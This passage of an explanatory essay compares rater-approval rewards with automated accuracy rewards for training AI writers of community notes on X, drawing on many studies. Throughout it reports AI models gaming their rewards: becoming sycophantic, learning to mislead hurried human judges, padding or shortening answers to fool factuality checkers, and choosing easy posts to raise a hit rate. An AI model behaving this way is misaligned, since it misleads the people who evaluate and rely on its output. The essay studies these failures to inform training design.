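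These experiments don't test the part of the problem that matters most for notes, which is that raters' approval itself includes s. The large reward model stands in for the raters, so its score corresponds to t + s, and the experiments measure only how well a smaller model predicts that sum. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second gap, between what people mark as good and what they want, and give the example of labellers who choose answers that only appear to match their intent. During RLCF training, predicted approval might keep rising after real approval had peaked, and accuracy might have peaked even earlier.

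### What a model could learn

The most obvious danger is that a model trained to maximise helpfulness scores could become very good at writing notes that are persuasive, emotionally resonant and apparently neutral, but false. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking". They expect the risk to grow as models become more capable, because a model that is better at research can also assemble respectable-looking evidence for almost any claim.

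A model trained on ratings could learn to write a familiar correction, such as "this video is old", without learning to check the date. After MSNBC posted a video of large crowds at a No Kings protest in Boston in October 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that the footage was from 2017. The footage was new, as CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports. Nothing suggests that training on ratings caused this mistake. The note never reached helpful status, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a tweet that he later deleted.

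A model could also learn to leave out true but unwelcome facts. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates 60 seconds before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 of these posts; 51 rebutted the claim and eight defended it. None reached helpful status, though most had plenty of ratings. Training on past scores like these would teach a model that direct rebuttals score poorly on such posts, which could push it towards vaguer notes.

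A reward based on raters' approval could also favour narrow replies, such as one that addresses only a screenshot, because they give raters fewer statements to dispute. On the original viral post, the first draft from X's own tool for collaborative notes said the results showed a batch in which Pratt had gained no votes while others had. News sites had briefly displayed exactly that, so the draft was accurate about the screenshot but misleading about the election. Later versions corrected it. DiResta attributes the error to what the tool checked, not to its training.

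Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, later built her own AI note writer and found a similar preference among raters. She described the bot in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* in October 2026. She had hoped to put local stories into context, for example by adding national research on voter fraud to a report of a single case, but raters often rejected notes that went beyond the specific allegation. They may have been right, since general background can be padding, but readers may also need it to see that a true story does not support a national conspiracy theory.

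Her bot also shows how a writer can end up choosing easy posts. It was meant for election claims, where even well-sourced notes often fail. When a false story spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, people and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts. The note from DiResta's bot got five ratings, and only about 2% of the notes had reached helpful status when she checked. X limits writers whose notes seldom succeed, so the bot began to write about health as well. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well, but raters strongly disapproved of notes saying that studies have found COVID vaccines safe or that ivermectin does not cure cancer.

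For DiResta, the easy notes served a purpose, because raising a bot's overall hit rate can let it write more notes on elections. Suppose a bot has a hit rate of 6% on elections and 20% on health. If it wrote only about elections, X would allow it about 22 notes a day. If two in seven of its notes are about health, its overall hit rate is 10% and its limit is 50, which leaves room for about 36 notes on elections. A system that only maximises its hit rate would drop elections altogether.

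This last problem can occur only if the system chooses its own posts or if training compares rewards across posts. In practice AI writers do choose their posts, and the easy ones are not necessarily those where readers most need a correction. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the posts it identified with false claims about the 2026 midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Disagreement among raters could explain most of these missing notes, since many notes on such claims are written but fail at the rating stage, but AI writers that avoided election posts would leave even more of them without notes.

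### Why the damage may be limited

Real ratings keep arriving after training. If a policy learns a trick that fools the reward model but not people, people will rate its notes poorly, and the next reward model can be trained on those ratings. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same training distance d into k rounds, each with fresh feedback, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × b × d. Retraining on new ratings could fix many of the failures that come from unfamiliar drafts.

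However, new ratings do not remove s, because it comes from the raters themselves. New ratings can correct a persuasive falsehood only if later raters notice what earlier ones missed. This is plausible for a prominent video, whose true date soon becomes public. Zesty Walnut Grackle itself later acknowledged its mistake about the protest in Boston. It is less plausible for a technical claim about a little-known company, because nothing may prompt anyone to look again after the first ratings.

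As another safeguard, Li and colleagues want human and AI notes to compete in the same pool, so that raters can choose the better one. A correct note can draw raters' attention to an error they would have missed if they had seen only the false note. There is some evidence that raters stop bad AI notes. CJR found two that raters rejected, one that dated an incident to September 2025 and placed it after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, and another that called him a private citizen. But almost anyone could detect these errors without opening a link.

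Competition works only if a rival writer has the right answer, enough raters see both notes, and those raters prefer the correct one. The writers must also make different mistakes. DiResta reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. If several writers learn from the same ratings, they may all acquire the same preference for s, and a second note from one of them would be a weak check on the first. Human writers and independently built bots are more useful as rivals, even when their average score is lower.

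If training stays mild, it may improve accuracy throughout. In the example with 16 drafts, accuracy rose with every increase in selection. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score also rose before it fell. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, which begins when optimisation goes too far beyond them. A policy that stays close to ordinary notes might therefore make fewer factual errors and write more clearly, without learning anything harmful.

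For this to work, accuracy and shared appeal must not conflict in the starting model's drafts, and training must stop early enough. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because their large reward model could score every answer. A developer training on bridging scores sees predicted approval, which may keep rising after accuracy peaks. The real ratings come later, and they include s. To find when accuracy starts to fall, someone would have to fact-check samples of notes from successive versions of the model.

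## What happened when other models were trained on people's approval?

The most direct evidence would come from training a note writer on bridging scores and having fact-checkers compare its notes from before and after training. Li and colleagues proposed such training but did not carry it out, and Miller and colleagues report no accuracy test for CN Grok. The closest evidence therefore comes from models trained on other kinds of approval, such as hearts in a chat app or the votes of a simulated audience. In these studies, training usually raised approval. Its effect on accuracy is less clear, partly because some of the researchers did not measure accuracy.

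### Statements that a divided group can accept

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at DeepMind that writes statements for people who disagree about politics. Participants in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, used these opinions to draft statements that the whole group might endorse. Participants then rated each statement for quality and for how much they agreed with it. Michiel Bakker later co-wrote Supernotes, which has a similar design.

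Bakker and colleagues trained the writer to imitate statements with high quality ratings. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which reads one person's opinion and a draft and scores how likely that person is to agree. For each new question, the writer produces 16 drafts, the reward model scores them for every member of the group, and the system picks the draft with the best combined score. The formula for combining the scores is

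W = [(1/n) × Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

where n is the size of the group, u_i is the predicted agreement of person i, and α determines how much the least satisfied people count. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, W approaches the score of the person who agrees least. (At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.) Suppose one draft scores 6, 6, 6 and 2 with four people, and another scores 4.5 with all of them. The first draft wins at α = 0, by 5.0 to 4.5, but loses at α = 2, by 4.0 to 4.5.

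With a balanced jury, the bridging score works like the average, and a higher α would give the reluctant camp more influence. But Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the versions they tried, either in average agreement or in the agreement of the strongest dissenter.

The system found common ground. Participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion by another member of their group 65% of the time. In 40.8% of rounds where the question had split the group, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. People's agreement also seems to have depended on whether the statement took their opinion into account, not only on how well it was written. When the system drafted a statement without seeing one person's opinion, that person tended to agree with it less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about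 the same.

These results don't show whether the statements became more or less accurate. Bakker and colleagues did not train for accuracy. They reviewed statements by hand and found them broadly accurate, but warned that some could be misleading or false. Community notes nearly always make checkable claims about the world, while the study's questions were mostly about what a government should do. A statement that "we" find the current speed limits appropriate can represent a group fairly without making such a claim.

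### Hearts as a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on users' reactions. People who use Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama chatbot, each with a different weight on this prediction. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on expert annotators' preferences. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

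| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version with the highest weight therefore began to say goodbye to people who had not finished talking, sometimes in every turn. Han and colleagues had checked that the reward model did not strongly favour long replies, a common problem. The length of replies hardly changed, but training still exploited the link between goodbyes and hearts.

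The reward model predicted hearts well, with an AUC of 0.85 on held-out conversations, the same as the rater model in Supernotes. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Users did give hearts to answers they thought were correct, but the reward model seems to have learned mostly about tone, and Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

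A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings could have the same weakness, although its training data would suit the purpose better. Users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts mainly for companionship, encouragement and personal writing, while raters on X judge whether a note is helpful. Han and colleagues did not report the factual accuracy of the three chatbots, so we don't know whether accuracy fell along with the helpfulness reward.

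### Sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and then withdrew it because it was sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's post-mortem of the incident and defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. By this definition, a model is sycophantic if it endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or questioned, but not if it agrees with a true claim.

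A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches a model to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which people compared language models' answers. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which the answers were equally agreeable.

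| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In the first two datasets, the preference for agreeable answers was modest, and some of it was justified because the user was right. In Community Alignment, it nearly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues collected that dataset's 233,319 comparisons from annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The contrast was sharpest when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In those cases, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

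This is encouraging for community notes because it suggests that a broad mix of raters won't necessarily reward flattery. But the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions to annotators, so the mix of people may not explain the contrast. Annotators also made their choices individually, and no rule favoured answers acceptable to opposing camps.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested whether a reward could make a model more sycophantic. They trained a small Llama model under 41 conditions, using an AI judge instead of people. One condition was a neutral baseline, and the other 40 came from 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, with one set of grading rules emphasising each value and another emphasising its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on rules that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with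 36.9% for the opposite rules and 37.9% for the baseline.

The difference between the two sets of rules appeared for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked those values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The result shows that a reward for a pleasant quality can teach sycophancy, but not that it usually does. The difference was small but still growing when training ended. It rose from 1.07 percentage points at step 250 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

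Under one set of rules, meant to reward social harmony, the judge favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". An AI model had written the rules after being asked for criteria that measured social harmony, and the request did not mention sycophancy. A note writer has little reason to flatter the poster, whose claim it is supposed to correct, but helpfulness ratings could likewise teach it to avoid direct rebuttals.

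Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, the largest effect they measured. A profile of someone else made little difference. Notes avoid this effect because everyone sees the same text, which the writer cannot adapt to each reader's opinions.

### Judges who cannot see the evidence

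*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues trained small models from 2023 on rewards that imitated human judgement. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

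| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more accurate. The models had invented evidence before training too, but afterwards the invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments were more consistent. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people wrote to check them.

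The results for the reading task now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained was given the passage, but the code had cut it so short that, by their estimate, the correct answer was impossible to work out in 86–88% of the examples. This setup could teach a model to argue persuasively but gave it little chance to learn to answer correctly.

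Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. They used the general reward model, which had learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50%, the rate of guessing, in the original experiment. When they went back to the missing and shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy again ended close to guessing, although it did not fall during training. The full passages therefore explain most of the improvement. Because the researchers brought back both faults together, we can't tell whether it mattered more to give the evidence to the writer or to the reward model.

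This is the best evidence among these studies that training on approval can make a model more accurate. The reward came from general human preferences, yet it led the model towards correct answers once the passage was available. But Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test how much the problems mattered.

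Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because people who judge a model's work in a hurry can't read everything either. This is an unconvincing defence of the original paper, which didn't mention the restriction, but it describes community notes fairly well, since some raters don't open links and the rater model in Supernotes can't. The restriction that Chandna and colleagues consider a bug could therefore be normal in training on community ratings, unless the reward model can read the sources.

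In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two drafts, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities who chose between them. These readers saw the drafts but not the articles behind them, so they too could not check what they read. El and Zou then trained the model on the draft that most readers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

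The social media posts are the most similar to notes, since a model had to turn a source into a short text for the public. The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which is the larger of two increases for Qwen. Disinformation fell for Llama.

| Social media posts with disinformation | Before training | Trained on preferred drafts | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
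| Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 articles. After training, the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 for Qwen and fell from about 80 to about 57 for Llama. The average rate for the two models rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. One false post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, while the article's figure was at least 78. A reader without the article had no reason to prefer the correct number.

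The other tasks gave more consistent results. Disinformation in election messages rose from 5.7% to about 7% in Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% in Llama, and misrepresentation in sales pitches rose slightly in both. This happened even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, so the model had learned something that also appealed to humans. They did not run this check for social media posts. The results suggest that competing for an uninformed audience often makes models slightly less truthful, though the effect depends on the model.

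### How notes differ

Notes are in several ways easier to judge than the texts in these experiments. The reading passages used by Wen and colleagues had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people need about a quarter of an hour to read, but the judges had three minutes. A note usually makes one or two claims and links to its sources, and a rater can often check the date of a photograph in less than a minute. Raters also have no time limit and can skip notes they feel unable to judge.

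On the other hand, volunteers on X aren't paid to check notes, and may spend a few seconds on each as they scroll through proposals. Wen and colleagues paid their reading judges $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the judges used nearly all of their time. When the source is a court ruling or a large table of statistics, even a careful volunteer may be in much the same position as those judges.

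A note also needs approval from several people, which helps a great deal if most of them would catch an error, but much less if most would miss it. Suppose ten raters, five from each camp, judge a false note, and at least seven must find it helpful. This threshold matches the average rating of 0.70 that a note needed in the earlier examples with a balanced jury. The table is based on Wen's acceptance rates for the first reading set-up, 41% before training and 65% after, and on the assumption that raters judge independently.

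| Chance that each rater accepts the error | Chance that the false note passes |
|---|---|
| 41% in both camps | 6% |
| 41% in one camp, 65% in the other | 22% |
| 65% in both camps | 52% |

If individuals are fooled 24 percentage points more often, the false note is more than eight times as likely to pass. Its chance of passing is less than half as high if one camp remains as sceptical as before because the note criticises its own side. Opposed raters therefore offer protection in partisan disputes that the simulated audiences and the users of Meta's chatbot did not.

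The acceptance rates come from a flawed experiment on a different task, so the table can't be used to predict how many false notes would pass on X. Real raters are also not independent. The same confident wording or familiar newspaper can mislead many of them at once, so ten raters may offer little more protection than one.

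## How would a reward for accuracy differ?

An accuracy reward scores a note by comparing its claims with evidence, whatever raters think of it. Most versions follow the same steps as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. A language model splits the text into single claims, each with one piece of information. A search finds passages about each claim, and another model judges whether those passages support it. The simplest reward is the share of claims with support:

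accuracy reward = S / T

where T is the number of claims and S the number of supported ones.

The note about the runway photograph makes two claims, that the picture dates from 2017 and that a particular newspaper first printed it. If the search finds the old newspaper page, the reward is 2/2, or 1. If the note names the wrong newspaper, the reward is 1/2. Calling the poster shameless would not change the reward, because an insult is not a claim a checker can verify.

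Researchers call this share precision, or P. A text that consists of one true sentence has perfect precision, so they often add a measure of how much the text covers, R. VeriScore, a widely used automated checker, calculates R by dividing S by K, the number of supported claims one would expect in that kind of text, and capping the result at 1. The combined score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) based K on the median number of claims in a group of models' answers. Changing the group moved the F1 of identical answers by more than 0.1.

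*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. The reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the text and the retrieved pages, and 0 if it finds even one. But the rule is more lenient about missing evidence. S/T counts a true claim that no page mentions as unsupported, whereas this rule lets it pass because nothing contradicts it. The difference matters for notes on events only a few hours old.

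### Where the verdict comes from

Training for accuracy usually relies on an automated checker with access to a search engine. One such checker, VeriScore, originally took about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, using 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by preparing a checklist of facts in advance.

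Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A checker with this bias would push a note writer towards well-documented facts, even when a less familiar fact was more useful. The choice of evidence also mattered. When the team replaced web search with the Wikipedia article on each person, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long biographies, and their ranking changed.

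Tian and colleagues also tried a method without outside evidence. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that agreed as the score. However, a mistake that the model makes consistently will get a high score. The method is also of little use for news that broke after the model was trained.

An obvious way to check a community note is to open the page it cites and judge whether the page supports the claim. Fu and colleagues' judge for health notes considers first whether the evidence is relevant, then whether the note represents it correctly, and only then the style. Such a test can catch a note that cites a real report for the wrong year, but not an error in the page itself. Training could also teach a model to find a page that agrees with whatever it has written.

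Professional fact-checkers can judge context and weigh conflicting sources, but they are slow. Tian and colleagues cite figures of about nine minutes to check a biography written by a model and about $2,000 to check 505 of them, or $4 each. The training run of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used four answers to each of about 4,000 questions. At those rates, checking all 16,000 answers would take professionals 2,400 hours and cost $64,000. A large company could afford this, but the run would have to stop for new verdicts each time the model changed. Having professionals check samples is more practical.

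Checking a claim takes almost no work once later events have settled it, as the next update of the vote count did in Los Angeles. Final election results, court rulings and revised statistics can settle other claims, but often only after weeks or months. They are therefore more useful for building a set of old posts with known answers than for scoring notes on today's news, and many claims are never settled so clearly.

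### What training on accuracy has achieved

Tian and colleagues had small Llama models write several biographies or medical answers for each prompt, then trained the models to prefer the response with more of its claims supported. In biographies, 10.5% of the claims made by their version of Llama 2 were false, compared with 25.2% for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. In medical answers, the shares were 21.7% and 36.4%. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a model trained on approval and one trained on accuracy. However, the accuracy-trained model was trained specifically for these two tasks, while Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant.

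The same automated checker supplied the training signal and measured the result, so Tian and colleagues also paid people to check answers from the Llama 1 version against Wikipedia. For biographies, people found an accuracy gain of 26 percentage points, about the same as the checker measured. For medical answers, they found a gain of 18 points where the checker measured 27, so perhaps a third of the gain it measured was an artefact of the checker.

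Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a later Llama model with a reward that has three parts:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. In the main version, λ was 0 and μ was 0.1. Average precision on six tests rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. Nearly half of the gain in precision came from an earlier stage in which the model imitated the most accurate of ten answers.

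Chen, Asai and colleagues used their all-or-nothing reward to reduce the share of false claims in long answers by 39.3% in the model Qwen3-8B. The trained model made almost as many correct claims as before. Its score on a general test of answer quality fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on VeriScore's graded reward. The researchers suggest that partial credit lets a model raise its score by changing its style.

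Two studies from 2026 found more mixed results. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of reward on four models and compared them with its own method. The table gives the average F1 on five tests.

| Model | Before training | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward | Luo's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
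| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The accuracy rewards clearly improved F1 for the Llama model but did little for the two smaller Qwen models. This may be consistent with the 39.3% reduction in false claims for Qwen3-8B, because F1 also depends on how much a model writes.

Luo and colleagues' method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to leave unreliable material out of its answer. This would suit a note writer, which could research many leads and publish only what it had confirmed. But the training labels and the final scores both came from VeriScore, so the gains may partly reflect the model learning what scores well on VeriScore.

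Amatya and colleagues reran five published methods and could not fully reproduce the results of any. They also trained one Llama model with each method and gave all five versions the same tests. None was substantially better than the untrained model. The only significant gains were 0.017 in F1 on one test and higher precision that came from answering in a few words. Their rerun of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method used about a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence against the full version. Luo and colleagues' result for a similar Llama model makes a real effect more likely.

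On balance, accuracy rewards can reduce false claims in small models, but it is uncertain by how much. The experiments tested models that mostly answered from memory. A model that writes notes can search for sources and open them, so it is more likely to misread a page or miss a detail than to misremember a fact. Training might have a larger or smaller effect on those mistakes than it had on errors of memory.

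### How a model can game the checker

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried other combinations of the three parts of their reward. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| What the reward included | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
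| Precision and a little detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision gave the worst answers, according to GPT-4o. It had learned to add true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

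Padding also hides errors. Suppose the false draft about murder figures makes one claim, that murders fell, and scores 0. If the model adds three true but trivial statements about how the police publish their statistics, the draft's share of supported claims rises to 3/4, while the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes this dilution and tries to prevent it by merging repeated claims and giving important ones more weight. But its weights measure how closely a claim matches a sentence in the answer, so an irrelevant statement with its own sentence could still receive a high weight.

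Amatya and colleagues found that 36% of the biographies written by their version of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. The reward rose with the number of such claims. But the other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, up to 46%, so this run does not show that training made irrelevant claims more common.

A model can also improve its precision by saying less. One method in the same study trained the model on short answers to quiz questions. On biographies, it had the highest precision of any method but averaged 0.4 supported claims per response. Training a model to decline when it is unsure can have a similar drawback. In Luo and colleagues' tests, this training cut the F1 of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 30.2.

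Notes on X can be at most 280 characters long, which leaves little room for padding. The greater danger is that a note writer says too little, because a short, vague note is an acceptable length and contains almost nothing for the checker to reject.

Better checkers would solve only part of the problem. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a small model explained the decisions of rules written as code, so its explanations could be checked exactly. Training on a lenient checker produced worse explanations than training on the exact one in every repetition, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The lenient checker also led the model to pad its explanations, which the overall F1 score did not show. Even a checker that applies its criteria correctly can reward worse answers if the criteria are incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*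 (2026), a trained model met more of the listed criteria than the original model, but judges who compared the answers as a whole preferred the original model's answers.

### The murder figures again

Draft C, which falsely said that murders had fallen, had the highest bridging score of the four drafts about murders in a city. An accuracy reward would give it 0 because police records contradict its claim, provided the checker notices that the cited report covers the wrong year. Draft B, which gives the correct figure and a link, gets 1, as does draft D, which says only that the data are provisional. Draft A, which gives the correct figure and attacks the poster, also gets 1 if the attack is true or pure opinion.

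The mean reward is 0.75, so a training step makes C less likely and makes each of the other three more likely by the same amount. If the starting model wrote all four drafts equally often, then after strong training it would write A, B and D a third of the time each. It would almost never write the falsehood, but two thirds of its notes would be either hostile or nearly useless.

A fifth draft, E, reads, "The city had fewer murders last year than in 2021, according to police records." If this is true and the link leads to the right table, E also gets 1. But readers would probably conclude that murders were falling, when they had just risen by 8%.

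*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public statements, calls a message misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence warrants. Every statement in such a message can be true. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example of someone who says "I have never lost a game of chess" but has never played.

Some researchers have tried to measure whether text misleads in this way. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a model compares a selection of facts from a news article with the full set and decides whether the selection would significantly mislead a reader. A selection can mislead because it leaves out caveats or counterevidence, even if it keeps much of the content. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) provides news previews for testing whether models can detect misleading omissions, judged against the full article. A note has no full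 article to compare it with, so a developer would first have to decide which facts readers need.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* suggests how to use such a list. Its target combines precision with coverage, the share of relevant true facts that an answer includes. Suppose the list for the post about murders has one entry, the 8% rise, and that precision and coverage count equally.

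| Draft | Claims supported | Facts covered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, hostile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: correct, with link | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: false, with real report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: data provisional | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E: true but misleading | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A and B now score higher than the vague draft and the misleading one. The reward still can't distinguish A from B, but the bridging score can. The result also depends heavily on the list. Few people would object to including last year's rise in a note about last year's murders, but for a post about immigration and crime, people would argue over which groups, years and offences belong on the list.

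### The two rewards point by point

| | Bridging score as reward | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Approval from raters who usually disagree | Whether evidence supports the claims |
| Who decides | Volunteers, through a model of their ratings | Whoever selects the checker and its sources |
| Speed in training | Fast once the reward model exists | Seconds with an automated checker, much longer with people |
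| Coverage | Any draft, but the reward model learns from notes that people rated | Claims for which evidence is available |
| Typical failure | Errors and omissions that please both camps | Vague, padded or selective notes |
| Contested subjects | A true note scores low if one camp rejects it | The score depends on which sources count as evidence |

During training, a simulated jury can score a draft's helpfulness and an automated checker can score its accuracy, each within seconds. The rewards differ more in how long it takes to find out whether those scores were right. Ratings from real volunteers arrive over hours or days, while a careful person can check a date or a statistic as soon as the model has written the draft.

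The accuracy reward can cover more posts because an automated judge can also score notes on posts where raters have not reached a verdict. Fu and colleagues' judge accepted 82.0% of EvoNote's notes on such posts, although no raters have confirmed its decisions.

But a checker has limits too. It may find no information about a local event that a witness could describe. It also can't determine whether a post needs a note at all, so an accurate note correcting a joke can get the full reward.

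On contested subjects, an accuracy reward would probably improve on ratings most when the dispute is about a checkable fact. If one camp disputes the result of a vote count, a checker with access to official records can reward the correct note however that camp reacts. An accuracy reward offers much less when the dispute is about whether a protest was "largely peaceful". Two people can agree on the number of arrests and still disagree about that description, so a checker that gave a verdict would be applying someone's definition.

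### Who should decide?

Li and colleagues want volunteers to remain the final judges of notes. They argue that professional fact-checking is slow and limited in scale, and that many people distrust it. They think people's trust in community notes depends on who evaluates them, not who writes them. They warn against AI notes becoming another form of top-down fact-checking.

To reward accuracy, someone would have to choose the sources of evidence and decide what to do when a government agency and a newspaper disagree. On X, this would probably be the company that owns the platform and trains its largest note writer. In Amatya and colleagues' results, changing the source of evidence altered the scores more than any of the training methods did. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* questions research that treats a single source, such as Wikipedia, as authoritative.

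Defenders of an accuracy reward can reply that approval from people who believed a claim doesn't show whether its correction is accurate. If people who believe that officials threw away ballots reject a correction, their ratings show only that it didn't convince them. An accuracy verdict can also include the claim and the passage used to judge it, so that critics can identify a specific mistake, whereas a low bridging score comes with no such explanation.

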